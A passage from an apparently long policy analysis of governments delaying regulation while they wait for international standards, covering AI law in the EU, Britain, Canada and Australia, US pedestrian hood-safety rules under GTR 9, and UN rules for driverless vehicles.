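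The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint was about influence on the standards' content. The published record does not show that companies deliberately slowed the committee, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the affiliations are secret.

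Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead criticises the delay for changing too little. Raposo argues that the Act over-regulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", so the delay only gives the EU more time. The unions would reject the claim that the Act over-regulates, but both criticisms imply that postponing a flawed law does not fix it.

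Calling the changes "cosmetic" is a little harsh. The amending law narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved AI in machinery largely to the separate machinery rules and simplified paperwork for mid-sized firms. It also treats systems that meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, as complying with the AI Act's cybersecurity duties, which makes one of the missing standards less urgent. But the main requirements for recruitment or credit-scoring systems are nearly the same as in 2024. If Raposo is right that these demand too much, the standards will not solve the problem, because a harmonised standard can specify a legal duty but not reduce it. Providers would then face the same burden in December 2027 as they did in August 2026, but with better guidance on how to comply.

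## AI legislation held back in Britain, Canada and Australia

Unlike the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia had no general AI law to postpone. Each planned general rules for risky AI between 2022 and 2024, but none of those plans became law. At first, international standards had little to do with the lack of legislation. British ministers gave several other reasons, and came to rely on the need for international agreement only in the autumn of 2026. Canadian and Australian ministers mostly cited economic growth and existing law.

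### Britain's promised bill

The new Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the session, that it would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would follow in 2025. It was meant to make the companies' voluntary promises on testing legally binding.

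But the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and in June that Kyle was planning a larger bill, which would also cover copyright, for the next session. The claim about the Trump administration came from unnamed Labour sources, not from a minister, but the government's conduct was consistent with it. In February, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which the British government said lacked practical clarity on global governance.

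In public, ministers talked about growth and Britain's existing laws. When MPs debated the risks of AI on 10 December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised new growth zones and more computing power for British researchers (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). Two months later, Narayan argued before the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data protection, equality and human rights law applied to AI as they did to any other statistical method, and that regulators mostly checked compliance after release (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

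Chi Onwurah, an MP attending as a guest, asked whether the government had carried out the review of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he knew of no single review covering AI as a whole. He named one gap, which the government was taking powers to close: some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for others. A minister who believes existing law is enough needs such a review to show it. By September the government had retreated from that position. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson: "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

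By the summer of 2026 Narayan had a better argument. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, was examining new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, though no law required the companies to allow it. In July, in the hearing published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with this access and that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by statute. Companies cooperated because AISI's testers were good. He did not rule out a statute, but anyone proposing one had to show that it would not endanger what he called a "very tenuous ability".

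The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard doubted that the access was worth so much. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results from a compressed testing period for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but he conceded that Britain could not stop a release. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had also pointed out that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. These delays happened even though Britain had no AI law, so declining to legislate had not made its access secure.

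### The turn to international agreement

Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling in early October to agree how far rules should go. Four days later, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that the challenges "cannot be addressed by a single country alone".

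On 30 November Burnham said he wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

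A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a domestic law. In interviews that weekend, he said that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" and that no single country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal requirement. He said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That is true, but few people who want a law expect it to eliminate the risks.

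Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with a clause that ministers added to their proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The two positions are compatible if the clause is a reserve power for emergencies, since companies may accept a rarely used power more readily than compulsory testing of every model. But a government that asks for this power evidently believes that one country can legislate for foreign developers. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

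Britain's reasons for not introducing an AI bill changed over time. The first, reported only through unnamed sources, was a wish to stay close to the United States. Next came confidence in existing law, and then fear of losing access to AI models, the British counterpart to the fear of losing investment. The need for international agreement came last, more than two years after the King's Speech. That reason may be sincere, and AI systems did become more dangerous in those two years, but it cannot explain why there was no bill in 2025.

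The British government also has not prepared a domestic law to go with the compact, so if the G20 fails to agree, British law stays as it is. The compact would commit other countries to principles, such as incident reporting and independent checks, that Britain has not written into its own law for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models.

### What Britain did in the meantime

Britain still acted on AI risks while legislation was held back. AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Two pilots that used frontier AI for defence helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).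 The latest budget added £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Ministers also legislated against harms with identifiable victims. They created criminal liability for AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material, and banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without consent. The cyber security bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government began considering how it could also learn of serious AI incidents and near misses.

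The developers of the most powerful models faced only requests. Narayan told them not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but no British authority can enforce this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps of this kind, including no legal power to obtain models or halt their release, no mandatory incident reporting, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The MPs observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about its safety. They recommended both domestic legislation and an international convention, and did not make the legislation depend on the convention.

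### Canada after Bill C-27

Canada came closer to a general AI law than Britain did. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, with fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 percent of global revenue for the worst offences. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. After much criticism, the minister proposed amendments in 2023 that listed the uses the term would cover, such as recruitment and health care. The amendments also brought the text closer to the EU's draft, so the government pursued international alignment by rewriting the bill rather than delaying it.

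The bill lapsed in January 2025 because Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session when he announced his resignation, not because anyone had decided to wait. After the election that April, the government decided not to revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits. He added that it was hard for Canada to act alone when neither the United States nor China wanted constraints. His main reason was therefore growth, supported by the conduct of larger countries, and he was not waiting for a standard from ISO or any other body.

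Canada had some binding law to fall back on, though less than Britain. Since 2019 a federal directive has required government departments to assess the impact of an automated decision system before they use it, and Quebec's privacy law requires organisations to tell people when a machine alone has made a decision about them. Companies that build advanced models have had a voluntary code since 2023. Canada opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024, with 50 million dollars over five years. In October 2026 Canada and Britain agreed to share information about frontier risks and cooperate on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

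### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and deployers would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep records, allow human oversight and give people a way to contest decisions. On the same day his department issued a voluntary standard with almost the same ten points. The voluntary standard drew on ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission rejected for the AI Act. Australia therefore had a published international standard and draft rules that fitted it, so the lack of a standard would have been a weak reason for stopping.

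Australia's case for dropping the guardrails rested on confidence in existing law and concern for growth. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. It wanted AI-specific rules only as a "last resort", and estimated that AI could add about 116 billion Australian dollars to the economy over ten years. In December Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, published a National AI Plan without the guardrails. The government would instead rely on existing laws, which it described as "largely technology-neutral". International alignment was a minor theme, and was an argument for the guardrails.

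The commission's advice was better in one respect than the British position in February 2026, because it made the pause depend on a review of the gaps. A government controls such a review, and the review could lead to a law. However, the government did not commit to legislating if the reviews found gaps.

Instead of the guardrails, Australia gave businesses guidance that cut the ten points to six practices, and provided almost 30 million dollars for an AI safety institute. From 10 December 2026, its privacy law is also due to require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people.

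### What the three governments could be waiting for

A government that wants to wait for an international text has several to choose from, some much further along than others.

| Instrument | Text | Date | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems | published | 2023 | none, unless a law adopts it |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | published | 2023 | none |
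| Council of Europe convention on AI | open for signature since September 2024 | in force about three months after the fifth ratification | binds states that ratify |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | signed on 9 November 2026 | no deadlines | none |
| Global framework sought by the UN Secretary-General | none yet | November 2027 | undecided |
| Manchester Compact | four guardrails in outline | G20 summit, November 2027 | undecided |

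ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima code have been ready for three years. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model may do. The Hiroshima code recommends that developers test advanced models, report incidents and publish what their systems can and cannot do, which covers much of what the promised British bill was for. Britain and Canada helped write the code as members of the G7, and either could have turned parts of it into law while still following an international text.

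The Council of Europe convention is the only one that creates legal obligations for states. Britain signed it the day it opened for signature, and Canada followed in February 2025. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence in February 2026, no signatory had ratified it. Narayan told the committee that he saw "no significant obstacles", only an extensive programme of work. Britain could ratify without any other state's consent, so the convention is a useful test of its intentions. But the convention would not have filled the gap on frontier models. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves out national security, and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies that aren't acting for a public authority.

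The Paris Call is newer and weaker. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that six countries, including Canada, and ten companies had promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no common risk limits for a legislature to copy.

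The two remaining plans are for 2027. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments are not obliged to meet that target. The compact is due at the Manchester summit, which Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, places in November 2027, while warning that Burnham's timeline could shift. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs both the United States and China on board. Either country can therefore block the compact, which under present policy is the closest thing Britain has to a plan for regulating frontier AI.

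The technical work is at an even earlier stage. In July 2026 the testing institutes of ten members, including Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, completed a first guide to good practice in evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to measure a model, but a legislature also has to decide what to do with the result. In October the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a first view of the practices that developers most urgently need. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says these "could later inform formal technical standards", and AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements. Under ISO's procedure, work at this stage would not yet have reached the first vote.

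The finished international texts are voluntary or unratified, and those due in 2027 have barely been written. None would require a country to delay its own rules. If the compact does produce a standard for frontier models, a domestic law would still be needed to put it into effect, and Britain could draft that law now.

### Whether a small market can act alone

Behind the changing reasons is an argument that deserves to be taken seriously. It holds that a country with few AI developers gains little by regulating alone, and it runs roughly as follows:

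1. The companies that train the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, out of reach of the country's law.
2. The country is a small part of their market, so they can respond to a strict rule by withholding their models or releasing them late.
3. Its businesses would then lose useful tools, and its testers would lose early sight of new models.
4. Dangerous models released elsewhere would harm it anyway.

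The fourth step is the strongest. If criminals abroad used an American or Chinese model to attack a British ministry, a British licence for that model would make no difference to them, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. Narayan told MPs in July that trying to stop such models was barely tractable and that Britain had to harden its defences. This is largely right for attacks from abroad.

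The second step depends on what the company would lose. Suppose it earns a profit of *g* a year in the country, complying costs *c* a year, and it expects to lose *d* a year because larger countries will copy the rule. It has a commercial reason to leave only if

*c* + *d* > *g*.

If the company's profit were 300 million pounds and testing cost 20 million, both invented figures, it would stay unless it valued the precedent at more than 280 million. A company may well leave a small country to make an example of it, since it would lose little profit by doing so.

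This has happened in both Canada and Australia. When Canada passed a law in 2023 that would have made large platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Australia had a similar dispute in 2021 and got news back after about a week by amending its bill. News brought Meta little money, so *g* was small and the precedent mattered more. But when Australia barred children under 16 from social media in December 2025, the big platforms closed those children's accounts and stayed, because leaving would have meant losing their adult users as well.

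If the model is right, a small country can copy a duty from the EU, or from California's law on frontier models, without waiting for a worldwide standard. A company that already has the same duty in a larger market has done most of the work of complying, so *c* is low, and the precedent it might fear has largely been set. This is also the simplest answer to Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law.

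AISI's early access is different, because a company earns nothing by granting it and could withdraw it without losing a customer. According to Constantin, officials fear that a new regulator could lead companies to withdraw this access. That is a good reason to keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies, but a weaker reason to have no enforcement at all. If companies cooperate only while nobody has powers over them, their goodwill is of limited use when they disagree with their testers.

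Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. How well this control over domestic use works depends on the harm. If an employer in Leeds or Brisbane uses recruitment software that turns someone down, the harm occurs there, and the local courts have jurisdiction over the employer wherever the developer is based. The Australian guardrails and the Canadian bill mostly covered uses like this, so the small-market argument was never a strong objection to them. It applies mainly to the British bill, which was aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

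Britain has more power over frontier AI companies than ministers suggest. In July Narayan told MPs that none of these companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. But in February he had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models work at DeepMind in King's Cross. British law can protect whistleblowers there, and British courts can hear claims from people harmed by a model. Two of the ten gaps that *Guardrails for growth* identifies concern whistleblowing and such claims. Google could avoid a whistleblowing law by moving the jobs abroad, but that would be expensive.

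Narayan has also offered evidence against the small-market argument. In his October speech he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and to have had the British position "upheld in practice", apparently a reference to Elon Musk and the sexualised images that people made with his chatbot Grok. A foreign company did change its conduct, but the case concerned one kind of output that most people find repugnant. A company would probably put up much more resistance to a general duty to submit its models for approval.

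A government can use public procurement to require test results even from companies outside its jurisdiction, because it can refuse to buy systems that lack them. Canada's directive shows that rules for the government's own use of AI can come years before a general law. Procurement rules affect only companies that want public contracts, and they work only if departments follow them. Onwurah asked Narayan what powers the Government Digital Service had to enforce the common standards it sets for government technology. He did not know, as it was outside his portfolio, and offered to write to her.

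The last reply is that a country can gain influence by moving first. Britain did so with its law on the security of connected devices and again with AISI, which it set up in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar institutes, often set up with British help. Within a year of Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, Britain had announced one too. Moving early is not enough, though. Other countries had little reason to copy Canada's bill, because the government had yet to define its central term. A country that wants others to follow needs a rule that works, and it can't test one while it waits for them to agree.

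## Pedestrian protection in American cars

The United States helped write an international standard for making car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians. Governments finished it in November 2008, and eighteen years later the United States still has no rule based on it. The lack of a standard may explain some of the delay before 2008, but not the delay since.

### What the 1998 Agreement asks of a country

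The 1958 treaty on vehicle regulations relies on type approval. The United States, which has manufacturers certify their own cars, never joined it. A second treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), is open to countries with either system, and the United States was the first to sign. Its members write Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), model rules that take effect in a country only once it puts them into its own law.

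A GTR needs a consensus vote, so a single objection from a member present can block it. A member that abstains counts as not voting. Under Article 7, each member that voted in favour must then submit the text to its usual rule-making process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously". It may decide against the text, but must then give the UN Secretary-General its reasons within 60 days. If it has not decided after a year, it must report what it has done and when it expects to decide, and report again every year until it decides.

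The treaty does not define "expeditiously" and sets no penalty for delay. Members are supposed to settle disputes by consultation. If that fails, the treaty's executive committee can decide, but only if the countries concerned agree to ask it, and it can require consensus. A country that neither adopts nor rejects a GTR therefore faces little more than a yearly report. The same duties now matter for the driverless-vehicle regulation of June 2026, which the United States endorsed, according to the official interviewed in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

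### Before the global text

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, recounts its early attempts at a pedestrian rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024). Its first proposal, in 1981, would have limited the force of a bumper on an adult's lower leg, but softer bumpers did not prove practicable and the agency dropped it. In August 1991 NHTSA held a public meeting on a plan to protect pedestrians' heads. All the manufacturers replied that they would need at least some major redesign. The agency shelved this plan too, because of the cost, doubts about the benefits and several other factors, including international harmonisation.

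Waiting was reasonable then, because regulators had no agreed test and a bad one could have forced expensive changes for little gain. NHTSA also took part in the international work. According to NHTSA (2008), it joined a research group that began analysing pedestrian accidents in 2001 and presented head tests to the UN's vehicle forum at the end of 2002. The treaty's executive committee approved the project in March 2004, with the European Commission as sponsor and Japan as chair. The resulting regulation, Global Technical Regulation No. 9 (GTR 9), took another four years and eight months.

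Europe and Japan did not wait for GTR 9 before regulating. Both had similar rules in force before 2008 and then led the drafting of the global text. The UN forum later turned GTR 9 into a regulation under the 1958 treaty, and this Regulation No. 127 has been in force since 17 November 2012, according to the United Nations (2012). The early rules gave Europe and Japan years of protection that the United States lacked, and they did not prevent a common standard. They probably made one easier to write, since the drafters could start from tests that manufacturers already used.

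### How the head test works

When a car hits a person crossing the road, the bumper usually strikes the leg first. The upper body then swings down and the head hits the hood or windshield. Laboratories simulate the head impact by firing a dummy head at the hood at 35 km/h, which represents a collision at 40 km/h. The child-size dummy head weighs 3.5 kg and the adult-size one weighs 4.5 kg.

A technician finds where a child's or an adult's head would land by holding a wire against the front of the car, from the ground up and over the hood. In NHTSA's version, the adult's zone begins where the child's ends, 1.7 metres along the wire.

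Sensors in the dummy head record how abruptly it slows. From these readings the laboratory calculates the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *A*^2.5

Here *A* is the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, in seconds. The laboratory picks the interval of at most 15 milliseconds that gives the highest score. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration over the same interval raises the score more than fivefold. NHTSA associates a score of 1,000 with an 11 percent risk of severe or worse brain injury, and 1,700 with a 36 percent risk.

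The score must stay within 1,000 over half of the child's zone and two thirds of both zones combined. Elsewhere it may reach 1,700, because some hard parts, such as hinges, are difficult to move or soften. A hood fails if it is too stiff or so soft that the head reaches the engine. A hood that slowed the head evenly from 35 km/h to rest would need nearly 5 centimetres of space to keep the score at 1,000. Real hoods need more because their resistance is uneven. Some manufacturers gain the space with a hood that pops up when a sensor detects a pedestrian.

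### Sixteen years without a proposal

The United States almost certainly voted for GTR 9. The consensus rule proves only that it did not object, but in the 2024 proposal NHTSA explains the duty of members that voted in favour and presents its own rulemaking as the first step in meeting it. NHTSA adds that the United States has not signed any of the later amendments, so it works from the original. The United States also knew it could avoid the duty by abstaining. Its representative abstained in November 2013, when members established a GTR on side collisions with poles, according to *Proposal for draft global technical regulation on Pole Side Impact*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle regulations.

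Two months before the 2008 vote, NHTSA had said that members would then have to start rulemaking, and that its own policy was to do so, with an analysis of costs and benefits in the United States. It started sixteen years later, after testing cars, studying injuries and discussing the wording of the GTR with other governments. Around the end of 2021, a UN working party's record on GlobalAutoRegs still described American rulemaking as "not yet started", while Japan, South Korea and the EU had rules in place.

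If the United States did vote yes, Article 7 called for it to submit eighteen yearly reports by November 2026. It has met this duty at least in part. GlobalAutoRegs' *Monitoring of the 1998 Agreement* (2024) lists an American status report on safety GTRs among the papers for a November 2024 session. Although a duty to report can expose a delay, it did not end the delay in this case.

NHTSA finally published its proposal on 19 September 2024. It covers cars, vans, SUVs and pickups up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), and would give manufacturers at least two years after a final rule to comply. It leaves out the GTR's leg tests, although in a 2019 NHTSA study these accounted for more than 60 percent of the GTR tests' expected effect on serious and fatal injuries. The head test matters more for the most severe injuries, so it was a sensible part to adopt first.

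As of December 2026, NHTSA has neither issued a final rule nor withdrawn the proposal. The rulemaking history in FR Tracker's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) lists one further notice, from November 2024.

### What the delay may have cost

NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent about 67 deaths a year, roughly one percent of American pedestrian deaths, though some of the people saved would still be injured. The agency puts the cost at about $3 to $4 per vehicle and the net benefit at $481 million to $593 million a year, depending on the discount rate. By these estimates, the benefits are more than ten times the costs.

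Eighteen years at 67 deaths a year comes to about 1,200 deaths. This estimate is too simple, because no agency could have put a rule into force on the day of the vote. Allowing two years to write it and two for manufacturers to comply leaves fourteen years, or about 940 deaths. A rule for new cars also takes effect gradually, as old cars leave the road. If that takes fifteen years at an even pace, the rule would have prevented only about 440 of those deaths by now. The other 500 are still to come, because cars sold during the delay will stay on the road and a rule for new cars would not cover them. The loss is similar to the one from exempt AI systems in Europe, except that cars eventually wear out.

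These multiplied totals are estimates, not measured tolls. NHTSA made its estimate for a recent fleet, and the fleet changed a great deal during the delay. Pickups, vans and SUVs rose from 52 percent of light-vehicle sales in 2011 to 77 percent in 2020. According to NHTSA, pedestrian deaths increased from 4,779 in 2013 to 7,522 in 2022. That increase may have little to do with hoods, but because fewer pedestrians died in the earlier years, the same rule might have prevented fewer deaths then.

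Many American cars also had the protection without a rule. NHTSA says that most vehicles sold in the United States on international platforms already have the head protection that GTR 9 requires. A manufacturer that has redesigned a hood for Europe has little reason to use a less protective one in the United States. The main gap is in models designed for the American market, which made up about 22 percent of sales in 2020 and include nearly all large SUVs and pickups. Even there the gap is uncertain, because neither the 2003 Dodge Ram nor the 2005 Chevrolet Silverado that NHTSA tested exceeded the head injury limit in any impact.

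Other errors may make the estimate of 67 too low. It already allows for automatic brakes that detect pedestrians, which few cars had in 2012. Without them, a better hood would probably have saved more people. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that NHTSA has since proposed postponing the braking requirement from September 2029 to September 2031. If the agency does postpone it, the hood rule will probably save more people in those two years than the agency calculated.

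The low cost in 2024 was partly due to the delay. In 1991, manufacturers warned of major redesigns, and by 2024 many had already made them for other markets. This is an argument for letting others regulate first, but it supports waiting only until the designs exist. It doesn't justify leaving out the American models that never had to meet a foreign rule.

### A common text with more than one meaning

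NHTSA's proposed rule departs from the wording of GTR 9, partly because the United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers determine for themselves whether their cars comply. Under type approval, a manufacturer and an authority can settle the meaning of an unclear phrase before the car goes on sale. American law also requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. NHTSA found some of the GTR's terms too vague for the American system and wrote more precise definitions and measuring procedures.

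NHTSA also wants a rule suited to American vehicles. It considers the GTR's head test usable on large pickups and SUVs, since the wire measures where a head would land on a front of any height. But on a tall vehicle, a child's head may hit the grille, which the test does not cover. NHTSA asked for comments on extending the test to the grille and on narrowing the untested border around the hood, which would require more of the hood to meet the limits.

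A more technical dispute is over which area the two-thirds requirement applies to. NHTSA applies it to the whole hood, including the border that the dummy heads do not strike. If a hood measured 1.5 square metres and its testable part 1.2, a manufacturer would have to make 1 square metre safe under NHTSA's reading, a quarter more than the 0.8 required if the fraction applied only to the testable part. NHTSA says that Regulation No. 127, the version in force in Europe, requires a smaller safe area than the agency's reading of the GTR does.

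A proposed third amendment to GTR 9 would have settled the question, but NHTSA did not support it because the change could shrink the tested area. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers and suppliers, backed the amendment's reading in a letter to the agency in July 2022 and met officials that December. The manufacturers have a fair point, because a company that designed a hood for the European reading may have to redesign it for the American one, and avoiding that was a major purpose of a global text. But the treaty's preamble recognises the right to adopt stricter rules, and American pedestrian deaths were rising.

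The UN task force on the amendment had failed to agree by December 2021 and suspended its work. This may explain a year or two of NHTSA's delay, but hardly all sixteen years. The agency could have proposed its own interpretation in 2010 and amended the rule later. It eventually proposed its own interpretation anyway, so the extra wait did not produce a common rule.

### The rating programme and its missing test procedures

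NHTSA also publishes safety ratings for new cars, and in 2021 Congress told it to include pedestrian protection. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of the methods of Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, starting with model year 2026. Manufacturers do not have to pass the tests of head and leg protection, but a car that does well enough gets credit on the agency's website.

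In April 2025 the Alliance asked for a delay of at least a year. It supported the new ratings in principle but complained that NHTSA had not published its test procedures, technical questions remained open, and manufacturers had less than a year to prepare. It also wanted graded scores instead of a pass or fail. NHTSA largely accepted the complaint about timing. In its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the agency conceded that its lateness had created uncertainty and postponed the start to model year 2027. It kept the pass-or-fail format and rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass on the first day.

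The missing document was therefore American, and NHTSA could write it without anyone else's consent. The agency promised to publish the procedures as a follow-up to the notice, and planned to use the extra year to finish its trial tests and work on two new databases. It gave a reason for the delay and set an end date, which it met. On 18 September 2026 it released the first results, in which 102 models from ten manufacturers passed, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

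Ratings can spread a safety technology without a legal requirement. When NHTSA began to recommend forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023 the share was 92 percent. But that took twelve years, and pedestrian protection benefits someone other than the pickup's buyer. NHTSA wrote in the 2024 proposal that ratings can supplement a safety standard but not replace it. Only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or reversing cameras while these were part of the ratings but not required.

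## Driverless vehicles before and after the UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. By then, driverless taxis had been carrying passengers for years in the United States and China, while most of Europe had only trials. Much of that difference comes from how each jurisdiction's law treats products that no rule covers.

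### What a single approval is worth

The 1958 Agreement, which rests on type approval, offers manufacturers a large reward for a common rule. Once an authority in one country has approved a vehicle type under a UN regulation, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle it builds is identical to it. Under Article 3 of the treaty, as revised by the United Nations (2016), every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". If an approval cost 5 million euros and forty countries each demanded their own, a manufacturer would pay 200 million to enter markets that one approval could open for 5 million. (Both figures are invented.)

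The strongest practical reason for waiting in this field is that a purely national approval opens only one market. The UN system also has a good record. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the system allowed the EU to repeal more than fifty of its own directives and replace them with UN regulations.

Yet the treaty doesn't require countries to wait. Article 1 lets them keep their own laws alongside a UN regulation if they accept UN approvals as an alternative. A country may also approve a single vehicle type whose new technology conflicts with an existing UN regulation, if four fifths of the members voting agree.

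Mutual recognition also has limits for driverless vehicles. It covers the vehicle but not its use, so taxi licences, traffic law and liability stay national. It also depends on the skill of the approving authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied in countries that only accept approvals. Britain answered that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals. A country without experts can therefore accept driverless cars, but it has to rely on the approving authority's judgement.

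### Who pays for a missing rule

Where the law requires approval before sale, a manufacturer usually cannot sell a product that no rule covers. The company loses revenue, and passengers go without the service. If a driverless vehicle would have been safer than a human driver, some people also die in crashes that it would have avoided. But the approval requirement also keeps badly designed driverless cars off the market, which prevents the crashes they would have caused.

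Under American self-certification, the same gap has the opposite effect. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all the existing federal standards, none of which tests how well its software drives. The company may then operate it wherever state law allows, and pedestrians bear the risk if the software is poor. The standards are an obstacle only for unusual designs. A vehicle without manual controls may conflict with standards written for human drivers, and its manufacturer then needs an exemption, which federal law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year. In *Technical Translation Research* (2025), NHTSA examined how 81 of its standards apply to such designs.

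Those harmed by the delay have the best reason to end it. Manufacturers in type-approval countries wanted the UN rules, and a few were "already in the starting blocks" when the forum adopted them, according to an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). An American company that already runs a robotaxi service has less to gain, although it may want to export its vehicles or to replace fifty sets of state rules with one. Pedestrians have the most to gain in the United States, but they aren't represented in the rule-making as manufacturers are.

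Most AI software is in the same position as the American robotaxi. A company does not need permission to sell a program that ranks job applicants, so the program stays in use while regulators wait for a standard. European vehicle regulators are therefore a poor precedent for AI, because driverless vehicles stayed off the road while they waited.

### What the forum adopted

The forum adopted the same technical rules in two votes. The parties to the 1958 Agreement voted for UN Regulation No. 185, which brings mutual recognition. The parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which each must write into its own law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both regulations cover automated systems at Level 3 and above. Level 3 systems drive in certain conditions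 but may ask the driver to take over. Neither regulation covers ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

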